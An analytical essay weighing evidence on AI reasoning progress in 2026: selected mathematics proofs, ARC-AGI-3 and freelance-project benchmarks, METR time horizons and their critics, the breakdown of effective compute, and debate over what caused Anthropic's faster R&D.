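OpenAI gave its model about 4,000 problems, and its staff picked the results they considered most significant, according to Chip.pl's *OpenAI ma model, którego nie udostępnia. Rozpracował setki zagadnień z matematyki* (2026). The resulting 722 manuscripts form 372 families, each of which may include alternative proofs and consequences of one result. The number of families is about 9% of the number of problems, but this is only a rough guide to the success rate because one problem can lead to several manuscripts and staff left some results out.

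Selection of this kind makes a model look more reliable than it is, but it can't make a false theorem true or explain why there were as many as 372 results. If an earlier model solved such problems once in every 1,000 attempts, a single pass through 4,000 problems would give only about four solutions, which a company could still present as a breakthrough.

A list that outsiders drew up is more informative. By one such ranking, which thezvi cites, the October release settled 90 of the 500 most important open problems in mathematics. Problems that outsiders set in advance would be better still. In February 2026 a group of mathematicians did this in First Proof, a challenge of ten research problems from their own fields, at least two of which had been open for years before the mathematicians solved them. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) presents the company's attempts at all ten.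 Repeating the exercise with both the latest models and older ones would address most of the worry about selection.

Another approach is to count discoveries over time, whoever makes them. Cunningham and Rush's study for METR, *Have We Seen an Acceleration in Discoveries?* (2026), examined public records of discoveries in mathematics, algorithms and computer security for signs that language models had sped them up. It appeared on 14 August, before the Navier–Stokes result and those that followed, so the series would be worth extending. Counting is also limited because it can give a minor Erdős problem as much weight as VP ≠ VNP.

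### Earlier human work

The models rely heavily on what people have already done. In November a committee of five outside experts accepted OpenAI's proof of the existence of quantum Yang–Mills theory, but in their report, Douglas, Gross and colleagues said that OpenAI had not properly credited the earlier human work on which the proof rests. The Navier–Stokes proof also set off a dispute over credit, which, according to Axios, raised the question of whether researchers can safely use the labs' tools for unpublished discoveries. Human experts were making progress on Unique Games as well. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to release a milestone result of their own as rumours of a proof spread.

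Human mathematicians also build on earlier work, and a proof that does so can still require a new ability. Whether it does depends on how much was left to do. Nothing was left to do on the Erdős problems that GPT-5 "solved" in October 2025, because the solutions were already in existing papers. For VP ≠ VNP, a great deal remained to be proved, if Gur is right about the available techniques. For Yang–Mills, the committee's complaint suggests that less remained than OpenAI's announcement implied. Judging a model's contribution therefore requires proper attribution of earlier work, which also matters for fairness.

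### Search or insight

A critic could accept all of this and still say that the models succeed by trying far more combinations of known ideas than any person would. The May result fits that description best. Erdős had asked how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. For five points, the maximum is seven pairs. For large n, he conjectured a limit that OpenAI's model showed to be wrong. The model "didn't pioneer any genuinely new techniques" but combined existing ideas from several subfields, according to an Ars Technica article reposted by SoylentNews. Quanta Magazine (2026) called the result innovative for bringing in ideas from a distant branch of mathematics, and reported that people substantially improved on it within weeks.

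The later results are harder to describe this way. Blindly trying combinations would not find even a proof that only recombines known ideas. If each of the 10,000 agents on Navier–Stokes had tried 1,000 of the 64 trillion sequences in the earlier example, together they would have covered about one in six million. A model that succeeds with so few attempts must have a good sense of where to look, which people usually call insight in mathematicians. The Unique Games code goes beyond recombination, because the model did not find it on a list of known techniques.

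### Solving and understanding

On 11 September, 25 winners of the Fields Medal published *A Severe Misalignment of AI in Mathematics*. They accepted that AI can now solve major problems, but objected that AI companies treat famous problems as a benchmark, when solving them is only a proxy for the real goal of understanding mathematics. A human proof of a famous conjecture usually adds to that understanding, because the person who found it can explain why it works and where else the idea might apply.

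In a paper from 24 November, OpenAI's model worked out how fast a computer can multiply large tables of numbers. While reading it, Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams of MIT noticed an intermediate step that would settle a different problem, open since the early 1970s. They read the step as showing that the number of logic gates a circuit needs to check a list for duplicates grows faster than the list. According to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI model solves 50-year-old computer science problem*, OpenAI had not announced this, and Zamir says it is unclear whether anyone there had noticed. The step doesn't yet have a complete Lean check of its own.

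The medallists' distinction does not undermine premise 3, which is about which problems a model can solve. It matters more for premise 5, that the result is worth the costs and risks. A lab that justifies a data centre by the science it will produce has to take into account the human work of understanding the proofs, which has barely begun. When the October results came out, Aaronson wrote that humans had apparently understood almost none of them yet.

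Some people also feel the loss personally. In *On OpenAI and Quantum Parallel Repetition*, Yuen (2026) describes "a complicated mix of feelings" at seeing a model settle a problem he had worked on for a couple of years as a graduate student.

AI may also help with the understanding. Moshkovitz found the Unique Games paper so badly written that she could not read it without AI. When she asked GPT-6 Astra for the properties of one key component, it assembled them from claims scattered throughout the paper.

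## Whether the reasoning carries over to unfamiliar and hard-to-check work

The labs' case is much stronger if a model that can prove VP ≠ VNP can also reason well about a disease, a failing business or a badly designed experiment. One reason to doubt that the skill carries over is that reinforcement learning works best with automatic checks, which exist for mathematics and code but not for most other work. Models trained this way may reason reliably mainly on the kinds of problems that can be checked automatically.

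The ARC Prize Foundation argues in *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that reasoning models can automate a field on two conditions: the base model already knows enough about the field, and the field provides exact feedback on correctness. The foundation argues that human reasoning doesn't depend on knowledge of a field in the same way.

Unfamiliar work and hard-to-check work need separate tests. A new board game may have very unfamiliar rules, but everyone can see who has won. Explaining a diagnosis to a frightened patient is everyday work for a doctor, but no program can grade it. A model could be excellent at new games and still explain diagnoses badly.

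### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, is the best-known test of reasoning in unfamiliar settings. It consists of turn-based games on a grid of 64 × 64 coloured cells. The player can press up to five keys, undo a move or click on a cell. The player has to work out what these actions do and what the goal is. The games contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols, and later levels combine rules from earlier ones. Of the 135 games, 110 are private and deliberately differ from the public ones.

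The score rewards efficiency. For each level a model completes, the number of actions a human needed is divided by the number the model needed, and the result is squared, with a cap for very short solutions. If a good human player needs 10 actions, a model that needs 20 gets 25% and one that needs 100 gets 1%. A low score can therefore mean that the model found the solution but took many unnecessary actions first. The foundation says that humans can solve every game, meaning that at least two of ten testers finished each one on their first encounter.

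When ARC-AGI-3 launched, the best model, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes how two later models failed that spring. In a game called cd82, Opus 4.7 had worked out by its sixth move that one key rotated a container and another poured paint, but it never worked out that it had to line up the container before pouring. GPT-5.5 mistook another game for the arcade classic Breakout. ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* concludes that Opus settled too confidently on wrong theories, while GPT-5.5 often named the right idea but failed to commit to it.

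Scores rose very quickly after that. The figures below come from ARC Prize, The Decoder and Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

| Model | Month in 2026 | Standard setup | Setup that keeps the model's reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | March | 0.5% | no figure |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | July | 7.8% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | October | 49.8% | 97.5% |
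| GPT-6.2 Astra | November | 70.3% | 100% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November | 81.2% | 97.7% |

The standard setup keeps the notes the model writes but discards its private reasoning after every action. The adapted setup keeps that reasoning too, and condenses it when it gets too long. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of cd82 with the adapted setup, while no model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

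TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* is more sceptical. GPT-6 Astra scored 96.7% on the adapted setup even with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points more than it scored on the standard setup at maximum effort. TNW also points out that many outlets, itself included, compared GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 99.9%, although the two figures come from different setups.

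Both the model and the setup affected the scores, but the model made the larger difference. Going from Sol to Astra added 55 points on the standard setup and 62 on the adapted one. Switching to the adapted setup, which keeps the model's reasoning, added 31 points for Sol and 37 for Astra. TNW's headline is therefore overstated.

The contents of the extra software also matter. *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, in The Decoder, reports that François Chollet, who devised the ARC tests, objects to software built with knowledge of the benchmark but accepts general settings that any customer can use. The foundation's own trials support this distinction. Software that researchers designed around three public games raised Opus 4.6 from 0% to 97% on one version of another game but left it at 0% on a different game. Remembering its own reasoning gives a player no information about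 the rules, and the human testers could remember theirs too. The adapted score is therefore the fairer estimate of what the model can do, though the standard score is more useful for comparing companies.

ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra needed fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. Astra wrote down each game's mechanics as logical rules and invented a shorthand to keep track of them. These results are hard to reconcile with ARC Prize's view, only a few months earlier, that highly efficient adaptation was still far off.

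The games may have been more familiar to the newer models than the foundation intended. It already suspects that labs trained on huge numbers of puzzles resembling ARC-AGI-1 and 2. Gemini 3, for instance, used those tests' number code for colours although the prompt hadn't mentioned it. A lab could generate thousands of practice games in the same way. But practice on the older puzzles isn't enough to do well on the games. In ARC Prize's results table, the model Inkling 2 Small scores 81.7% on ARC-AGI-2 and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3.

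Small systems designed for the games can do well at them. In the 2026 ARC Prize contest, whose winning programs anyone can run offline, Tufa Labs scored 72.56% on ARC-AGI-3, Faisal reports. The contest uses a different set of private games, so this score isn't directly comparable with GPT-6.2 Astra's 70.3%, but it counts against premise 4 for this kind of reasoning. The defence of large models is that nobody designed them for these games and they can do many other things.

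ARC Prize calls Astra's result meaningful progress towards generalisation, but warns that the games have fixed rules and definite goals, unlike most of the real world. ARC-AGI-3 provides good evidence about unfamiliar settings, but almost none about work that is hard to check, because every level ends in an unmistakable win.

### Towers and river crossings

A year earlier, *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple, had seemed to show that reasoning models fail completely on puzzles beyond a certain difficulty. It used four puzzles that could be made harder without changing the rules, and a program checked every move. In one of them, the Tower of Hanoi, the player moves a stack of discs from one peg to another, one at a time, and may never put a larger disc on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n discs takes 2ⁿ − 1 moves, so three discs need 7 moves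 and ten need 1,023.

The researchers compared reasoning models such as Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek's R1 with counterparts that answered without long reasoning. The counterparts did as well or better on the easiest puzzles, and the reasoning models did better on harder ones. On the hardest, both scored zero. As the puzzles approached that difficulty, the reasoning models wrote less, although they had plenty of tokens left. Giving them the correct algorithm hardly helped.

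Alex Lawsen wrote a half-joking reply, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, which lists the model Claude Opus as a co-author. He objected that the river-crossing puzzle has no solution with six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three, yet the test counted every answer to those versions as a failure. He also objected that long solutions did not fit within the output limit.

The objection about the river crossing is correct. Output limits explain less of the models' failure on the tower. At about 10 tokens per move, a ten-disc solution takes 10,000 tokens, and the limit was 64,000. Solutions exceed the limit only at around 13 discs, well after the models had started to fail. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025), by Dellibarda Varela and colleagues, repeated the tests and found similar results. Models still struggled with the tower at about eight discs, but they solved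 river crossings with more than 100 pairs when given only solvable versions.

Later systems got far beyond eight discs. In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025), Meyerson and colleagues solved the 20-disc tower, which took 1,048,575 moves, without an error. They gave the strategy to a small model, GPT-4.1 mini, asked for one move at a time and took votes on each. The result shows how far checking can make up for an unreliable model, but it offers little evidence of whether the model could have found the strategy itself. GPT-5's 2,100 consecutive steps in the running-total test are better evidence that single models improved at execution. The Apple experiment found real weaknesses in the models of early 2025, but it gave no good reason to think those weaknesses were permanent.

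### Time horizons and their critics

To compute a time horizon, METR starts by timing people with reasonable expertise. As David Rein explained on AXRP, METR takes the geometric mean of the successful attempts, so that one very slow person doesn't dominate. Picking out the file that probably contains a password takes a few seconds, writing a short script to process a data file takes minutes, and repairing a neural network with scrambled internals takes about eight hours. The model then attempts the tasks, and METR fits an S-shaped curve to its results:

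P(t) = 1 / (1 + (t/h)ᵇ)

A model's chance of success on a task that takes people time t can be estimated as P = 1/(1 + (t/h)^b), where h is the 50% horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Marcus, in *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, cites a 50% horizon of 16 hours for Anthropic's Claude Mythos, and Naam, in *The Real World vs the Graphs*, puts the 80% horizon of Mythos Preview at 4 hours. Together, these figures give b = 1, so the curve predicts 94% success on one-hour tasks and 33% on 32-hour tasks.

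The estimates become very uncertain once a model can do most of the hardest tasks. Lee (2026) reports in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that METR's interval for Opus 4.6 ran from 5 to 66 hours. METR's Joel Becker told Lee that adding or removing one task could move the estimate from about 14.5 hours to 8 or 20. Longer tasks would help, but hiring one programmer to do a single 160-hour task would cost at least $8,000.

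*Against the METR graph*, by Witkin, makes more basic complaints. METR used about three human completion times per task, mostly from people it found through its staff's contacts. About a third of the tasks in its main set have public solutions that models may have memorised. METR also rated how "messy" its tasks were, for example whether a single mistake could ruin everything, and no model at the time succeeded on more than 30% of the messier half. Witkin thinks this should have been the headline result.

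METR's original paper partly answers this by showing that models improved at about the same rate on the messier half of the tasks. That is much better evidence for the trend than for the absolute task lengths. Even on ordinary programming tasks, passing the tests is a generous standard. In March 2026 METR's *Notes* reported that software maintainers would reject about half of the AI-written changes that had passed a standard benchmark's tests. Rein also accepts that software results probably overstate what models can do in fields that developers have focused on less.

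### Research tasks inside OpenAI

Records of real work avoid some of these problems. OpenAI's November update, *Research acceleration* (2026), estimates how often agents working without help complete the tasks that the company's researchers give them. On tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the estimated success rate rose from 23% in March to 46% in October.

| Kind of work | Success without help |
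|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Launching training runs | 35% |
| Building training and evaluation environments | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving | 25% |

Some of these figures come from iXBT's *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026) and TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. They show that agents don't always do best on work that a program can check. Serving code has the lowest success rate, even though engineers can test whether it runs and how fast. Agents usually manage to explain a technical point to a colleague, which is harder to mark automatically. The comparison is loose because the kinds of work may differ in length, but the size and complexity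 of the surrounding system seem to matter at least as much as whether a program can check the answer.

Agents contribute least to deciding what is worth trying, and those decisions may take months to check. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la* (2026) reports that OpenAI's pretraining researchers credited people with every central idea behind GPT-6 Astra. For GPT-6.2 Astra, one pretraining researcher credited OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, with key insights. The researchers working on later training still credited people with all the ideas they named. Some researchers complained that agents lack taste in research, and another had no confidence that people would keep their advantage for long.

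Ramez Naam, a technology writer, uses records like these to argue that benchmark horizons are badly misleading. He estimates that agents succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 16 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google, while the benchmark trend implies horizons 33 and 41 times as long, respectively. He has already raised the OpenAI figure to allow for ambiguous or impossible tasks.

A rough calculation from OpenAI's published rates and METR's curve supports his figure for the company, assuming the two groups of tasks last about 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

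| Month | Success on 2–4 hours | Success on 4–8 hours | Implied 50% horizon | Implied 80% horizon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| March | 23% | 13% | 51 minutes | 13 minutes |
| October | 46% | 35% | 2.2 hours | 16 minutes |

The same calculation also shows how much the result depends on the chosen success rate. Naam's comparison implies a benchmark horizon of about 8.8 hours at 80%. If the 50% horizon is four times as long, as it was for Mythos, it is about 35 hours, or 16 times OpenAI's 2.2 hours. Growth depends even more on the success rate. At 50%, the horizon doubled roughly every five months, faster than the seven months Rein gave in 2025, while at 80% it barely changed. But the 80% lengths lie far outside the two groups of tasks, so they are much less certain.

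Defenders of the benchmark can explain much of the gap. METR times people who are new to a task, and Naam acknowledges that someone who works in the same code every day can be up to ten times faster. If OpenAI's estimates are based on how long its own researchers would take, that could reduce a 33-fold gap to about threefold. Naam's benchmark figure is also an extrapolation from ECI scores, because METR's tasks can no longer measure the best models precisely. OpenAI also warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they delegate. If they give agents harder work as the agents improve, success rates understate progress.

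These replies support METR's measurements more than the way people use them. Naam's figures are the better guide for an employer who wants to know how much of an experienced employee's time an agent can save. But those figures don't show that agents contribute little to research, because researchers can check the work and try again. According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, METR's investigation inside Anthropic found that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before, and that AI-assisted research was probably responsible for most of the change.

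### Freelance projects

The Remote Labor Index is the best public test of work that only people can judge. Mazeika and colleagues introduced it in October 2025 with 240 projects that freelancers had completed for pay, including animation, architecture, game design and data analysis. The projects took the freelancers about 29 hours on average. An AI agent gets the same brief and files, and human evaluators decide whether a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good as the freelancer's.

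At first, the best agent successfully completed 2.5% of the projects. Common failures included damaged files, missing parts and amateurish work. In November 2026, Anthropic reported success rates of 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra.

This rise is the strongest evidence that the gains extend beyond work that can be checked automatically. A lab could have trained on similar projects, perhaps with another model as the judge, but even then the training would have worked without an exact test of correctness. Still, GPT-6 Astra scored near the maximum on ARC-AGI-3 but failed about four in five freelance projects. Skill at unfamiliar games evidently doesn't guarantee the software skills, visual judgement and attention to a client's wishes that these jobs need.

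### Reliability and symbolic tools

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and long-standing critic of deep learning, accepts that models have become much better at programming but objects to what people infer from it. A 50% success rate is a low bar, and a company that sends an agent's work straight to customers may need 99%. On the Mythos curve above, the horizon falls from 16 hours at 50% to 51 minutes at 95% and about 10 minutes at 99%.

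He adds that much of the recent progress probably came from code interpreters, proof checkers and the software around the model, which are symbolic tools that work by explicit rules. Such tools help most in mathematics and programming, where answers can be formally checked. If he is right, the gains may not extend to less formal work, and they do little to justify spending another trillion dollars on scaling.

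OpenAI's figures give the point about reliability some support, since the implied 80% horizon hardly grew while the 50% horizon more than doubled. But many uses don't need an unsupervised agent. If checking a four-hour task takes 20 minutes, an agent that succeeds half the time saves an average of 100 minutes per attempt. If checking takes three hours, however, using the same agent adds an hour on average. Marcus's argument is therefore strongest for work that is hard to check, where a person may have to redo much of the reasoning to find the mistake.

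Some good evidence also supports the argument about tools. For some reasoning, explicit rules are a very cheap supplement to compute. In Case and Danger's *Understanding is Compression, Problem-Solving is Search, Intuition is Pattern-Matching*, a program with no neural network scored 13% on public ARC-AGI-2 puzzles for $0.000035 each. Combined with the previous year's winning neural system, it scored 32% on the contest's leaderboard, while that system had scored 24% in the earlier contest.

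Such tools can't account for most of the recent gains, however. ARC Prize supplies no tools on its official ARC-AGI-3 runs, and with the same setup the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% between two OpenAI models released two months apart. Astra wrote explicit rules for the games, much as Marcus would recommend, but it wrote them itself. A proof checker doesn't help with an architectural drawing either. Marcus expected Mythos to score below 20% on the Remote Labor Index, and perhaps below 10%. Whatever Mythos would have scored, Fable 5.2 had reached twice the higher figure by November.

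## How much of the gain is due to compute, and what forecasts follow

Marcus disputes premise 4, that the reasoning needs the compute, when he objects to spending another trillion dollars on scaling. "Needs" could mean three things here. Compute could be necessary, meaning that no available method would produce the same reasoning in a smaller run. It could be sufficient, meaning that a lab could get the reasoning by adding chips and changing nothing else. Or it could be the cheapest means, meaning that extra chips cost less than finding a better method.

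Suppose a lab could produce the model it wants with its current methods in a $500 million training run. Its researchers believe that a better method would need only a $50 million run, and that finding the method would cost $300 million. If they are right, the larger run would work but is unnecessary, because the lab could get the same model for $350 million in total. If $250 million of the search budget goes to compute for experiments, the lab would still spend $300 million on compute, six times the cost of the final run.

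OpenAI's o3 far outscored GPT-4.5 even though o3 had a higher loss, which is evidence against the idea that more pretraining compute is sufficient for high-level reasoning. It is harder to judge whether compute is necessary and whether it is the cheapest way to achieve such reasoning.

### Effective compute

Effective compute is physical compute multiplied by compute efficiency. It is the amount of compute a lab would have needed to reach the same performance with an older set of methods.

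Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, works through an example with invented numbers. A company trains its best 2025 model with 10²⁵ FLOP and its best 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵. With the 2025 methods, it would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match the 2026 model. Effective compute therefore grew tenfold, with a factor of 3 from chips and a factor of 3.3 from better methods and data. Since the factors multiply, it makes sense to divide the credit in proportion to their logarithms, which attributes 48% of the gain to chips.

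### Data and model design in small runs

The best public attempt to break down the efficiency factor comes from the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and Jerry Han. They took a published training recipe and a public dataset for each year from 2019 to 2025, then trained small models on combinations of these recipes and datasets. They compared the models on ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple choice, because models trained on different text can't be compared by loss.

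At a budget of 10¹⁹ FLOP, six years of better data made training 12.0 times as efficient, and six years of better model recipes made it 3.7 times as efficient. The two gains were mostly independent, so together they made training about 44 times as efficient, nearly a doubling every year with no increase in compute. Data accounts for about two thirds of the combined gain on a logarithmic scale.

The 2019 dataset contained about 9 billion tokens from web pages that Reddit users had linked to and upvoted. By 2025 the public datasets drew on the whole web, and their makers had trained classifiers to predict which pages would improve a model.

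Most of the compute that a 2019 recipe needed for easy multiple-choice questions was unnecessary. Open problems in mathematics are far harder than those questions. One H100 chip at 35% utilisation performs 10¹⁹ FLOP in about eight hours, and a run of 10²⁶ FLOP uses ten million times as much compute.

Patel and Han warn against concluding that data work mattered and model work didn't. Small models gain a lot from careful filtering of their training data because they have little capacity. Large models have capacity to spare, and a lab that filters too strictly has to repeat the same text dozens of times, which gives worse results than using more text of lower average quality. Much of the work on model design went into making large runs possible. As runs grow, memory runs out and the signals that adjust the parameters can explode or vanish. Fixes for these problems may be indispensable in a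 run on 200,000 chips, even though they add very little to a run that fits on one.

Their experiment also leaves out synthetic data, text that models write for other models to learn from. Labs use a lot of it, and generating it takes compute, so some of a frontier lab's apparent gain from data comes from inference compute used earlier. The same is true of the attempts that models learn from in RL.

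### Methods that pay off only in large runs

Some methods are scale-dependent, meaning they help little in small runs and a lot in large ones. Davidson gives the example of a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of a model's parameters for each token. It might be 1.1 times as efficient as an ordinary model at 10²⁰ FLOP and 4 times as efficient at 10²⁵. A researcher with only enough compute for the smaller run might reasonably drop the idea.

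Scale-dependent methods also make the split in the earlier example depend on the order of counting. Davidson supposes that the 2026 methods, tried at the 2025 scale of 10²⁵ FLOP, would only match what the old methods achieve with 2.5 × 10²⁵ FLOP. Counting the better methods first gives a factor of 2.5 for the methods and 4 for the extra chips, while counting the chips first gives 3 for the chips and 3.3 for the methods. The chips' share of the same tenfold gain is therefore 60% or 48%. Either count is valid, because a factor of 1.33 came only from combining the new methods with the extra chips.

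Davidson's own concern is a software intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI software faster and faster while the stock of chips stays about the same. Many models of this process depend on a number r, the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort. If r is above 1, each round of improvement adds enough research effort to make the next one come faster, whereas below 1 progress fizzles out.

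Measuring r while compute is growing overstates it, because the growth in compute adds to the value of the methods. In the example above, holding compute fixed cuts the yearly efficiency gain from 3.3 to 2.5, which lowers r by about a quarter. An r of 1.2 would fall to 0.9, below the threshold.

Davidson nevertheless expects the correction to be small in practice, because he guesses that AI companies measure their progress every few months. Once a method is part of the old recipe, any later rise in its value counts as a gain from scale. This is a fair reply about r, but it also means that a company can shift credit from methods to compute by measuring more often. A lab's statement that most of its gains are algorithmic therefore means little unless the lab also says how often it measures. Davidson asks the companies to publish how their new methods perform at the previous year's scale, which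 would settle the matter.

Testing ideas costs far more at large scale. At an assumed $2 per H100-hour, one of Patel and Han's largest runs would cost about $16. A test at 10²⁴ FLOP, a hundredth of 10²⁶, takes about 800,000 H100-hours and costs $1.6 million. A lab could try 100,000 ways of filtering data at small scale for the price of one trial of a method that works only at large scale. If most future gains come from cheap tests, a lab with modest compute can keep up. If they come from scale-dependent methods, labs need compute to find the ideas as well as to use them.

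This makes premise 4 weak as a claim about the size of a single training run. According to IT之家, Anthropic's Sam McCandlish expects progress to keep speeding up as AI takes over research on algorithms, even if training runs hardly grow. The premise is much stronger as a claim about whole research programmes, because somebody has to run the experiments before anyone can train an efficient model.

### The speed-up that came with reasoning models

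The first clear acceleration in AI progress, in 2024, followed a change of method. If physical compute were the main cause of progress, acceleration should follow faster growth in compute instead. In an April 2026 report, *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?*, Epoch AI fitted eight kinds of curve to four measures of capability and checked how well each curve predicted later results. Progress had sped up on three of the measures: the ECI, METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks. A pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models and one for the rest, predicted best overall. Reasoning models made a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others.

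The fourth measure, from the programming benchmark WeirdML, showed no acceleration. WeirdML allows only five attempts to submit working code and provides no tools, and Epoch AI notes that labs have not aimed their recent RL at such settings. The result would make sense if the new methods helped mainly by putting extra compute to use in training and at answer time. But WeirdML has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so a change in its trend would be hard to detect.

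Forecasts depend more on the shape of the curve than on its recent slope. Two straight lines mean that progress sped up once and then continued at the faster rate, so speeding up again would take another invention. A hyperbola, one of the other curves that Epoch AI tried, keeps getting steeper and reaches infinity at a finite date. Several accelerating curves fitted individual measures about as well as the straight lines did, so these data can't rule out either steady progress or continued acceleration.

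### Anthropic's doubled pace

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence of a later acceleration. A METR team spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 of its staff. They found that the company's scores on its own capability index, the AECI, had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

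Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the choices of analysis, and is 1.4 when all developers' models are included. Anthropic may have understated its earlier results, or it may tune its models to benchmarks less than other companies do. Chan and Huamani report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, for the Associated Press, that METR also warned the speed-up might apply only to well-specified tasks, which a program or a language model can grade.

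METR guesses that about 80% of the acceleration is due to Anthropic's use of AI in research. If the old pace is 1 and the new pace is 1.9, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the 0.9 increase, and without it the company would be moving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause, but thinks factors other than AI played a large part in late 2025.

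The 80% figure is hard for outsiders to check because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The rest is suggestive at best. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that employees in informal Slack polls put their speed-up at as much as 12-fold, which METR treated as very weak evidence. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, started from Anthropic's report that its staff were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021 to 2024. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, standard economic models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's output. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, which is understandable because the value of the code may not rise in proportion to its volume.

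Forecasters had expected a smaller gain. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, for example, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year, according to thezvi.

### Who bought the experiments?

The main challenge to METR's figure is that researchers with AI help also use more chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, borrows a model from Greenblatt in which software progress is proportional to

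labour^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

where labour includes the work of AI agents. Suppose progress has doubled. If R&D compute hadn't changed, AI would have had to multiply labour by about 3.5. But a company whose researchers suddenly have twice as many ideas worth testing has every reason to give them twice as many chips. In that case, AI only had to double labour, and it deserves 55% of the credit, with compute taking the other 45%. Applied to METR's 80%, that leaves AI with 44% of the acceleration and R&D compute with 36%. Kwa's figure of "more than double" fits either account.

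Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), a summary of the post by a Claude model, quotes a researcher METR interviewed who described being "now only bottlenecked on ideas & compute, no longer bottlenecked on code". It also reports Tadepalli's concession that the calculation has a weak point, because it assumes each extra unit of compute costs the same. If chips got much more expensive as Anthropic used more of them, the company would have added fewer, and AI would account for more of the gain.

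A more basic difficulty is that R&D compute was growing long before 2025. OpenAI's total compute grew about 17-fold in two years. If R&D kept its share and the formula held without adjustment, that growth alone would have made OpenAI's progress 3.6 times as fast, but no such speedup occurred. Improvements evidently get harder to find, so steady growth in compute only keeps progress steady. Compute can therefore explain an acceleration only if it grew faster than before.

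In a second November post, *Updates from METR report*, Tom Davidson (2026) writes that labour growth accelerated and compute growth did not. METR's published statement, however, rules out faster growth only in training compute, which is budgeted separately from experiments. In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent on R&D compute at nearly three times its 2025 rate. Comparing that increase with the growth in its spending in 2023 and 2024 would help considerably in deciding between Tadepalli and Davidson.

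Others question whether AI-assisted research is the main cause. nostalgebraist suspects that Anthropic began large-scale RL later than OpenAI, and points out that Anthropic's late speedup also appears in the public ECI and looks much like OpenAI's in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be the reason. If agents had caused a second doubling on top of the one from RL, the industry's best models should now be improving at four times the original rate, and they aren't. METR's remark about late 2025 is compatible with the RL explanation, which is less convincing for the most recent months unless the gains from RL are still growing.

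In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) had Claude redraw METR's chart and found that the scores also fit a jump with the arrival of Mythos, Anthropic's largest line of models, followed by a slope about 1.6 times the old one. A jump that comes from a bigger model is a gain from physical compute and won't recur until the next increase in size. dprkay also lists hiring as a possible cause. Two of the eleven researchers quoted in METR's report mentioned it, one as the biggest factor.

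Even METR's 80% required compute, because the AI that helps with research runs on chips. According to dprkay's reading of an OpenAI chart, spending by a researcher at the 90th percentile doubled between 10 July and 15 August, to $7,500 a day. That comes to $1.9 million a year over 250 working days. Three more doublings would take it to $15 million. Even if the real cost is a tenth of the list price, that would be $1.5 million a year, more than most companies would pay for an assistant.

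### If compute growth slows

Limits on funding and chip supply are likely to slow the growth of compute before 2030. The effect on progress depends on which explanation of the recent gains is right.

| Explanation for Anthropic's faster progress | What happens when compute growth slows |
|---|---|
| Mostly AI labour (METR) | Progress stays fast until experiments become the bottleneck |
| AI labour together with more R&D compute (Tadepalli) | Progress slows soon, because new ideas wait longer for a test |
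| RL on a large scale, begun late (nostalgebraist) | Progress stays steady while RL keeps paying, with no further acceleration |
| A larger model, plus a steeper trend (dprkay) | Jumps from larger models become rarer, and the smaller speed-up remains |

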